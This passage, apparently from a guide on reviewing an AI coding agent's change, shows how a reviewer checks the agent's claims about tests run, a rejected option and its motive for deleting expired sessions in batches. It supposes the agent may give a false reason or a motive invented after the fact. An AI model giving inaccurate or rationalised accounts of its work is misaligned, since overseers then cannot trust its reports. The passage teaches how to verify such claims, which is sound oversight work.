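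When the agent claims that it ran a test, Ana can look for test output from after its last edit, which some tools attach to the claim, or run the suite again herself. She then has to check what the tests cover. If none of them creates more than 1,000 expired sessions, the suite would pass even if the job stopped after the first group.

**A claim that an option was rejected for a stated reason** includes a second claim, that the reason is true. Here the reason is that a single delete command would lock the table for several minutes. Some databases lock the whole table during a large deletion and others lock only the affected rows, so Ana runs the command on a copy of the database while a second program reads and writes sessions. If the copy stays responsive, the stated reason is false for this system, and she can ask for the simpler command.

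The other claim is that the agent considered and rejected this option before settling on groups. Ana would have to search the session log to check that, but she can decide whether to merge without checking.

The last sentence is a claim about the agent's motive, and Ana can check the facts behind it. She can look up whether any clinics open while the job is running and measure whether deleting in groups keeps the site responsive. If both are true, keeping the site responsive for the clinics is a good reason to delete in groups. But the agent may have used groups because another job in the same folder did, and thought of the clinics only when it wrote the description.

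To find out, she would need to run the agent many times in a counterfactual test, which would take her far longer than deciding afresh how to delete some expired sessions. She can therefore leave the agent's aim unverified and approve or reject the change based on the code, the tests and the behaviour of the database. If she copies the description into an ADR, she should leave out "my aim was" and write that deleting in groups keeps the site responsive for clinics that open early.
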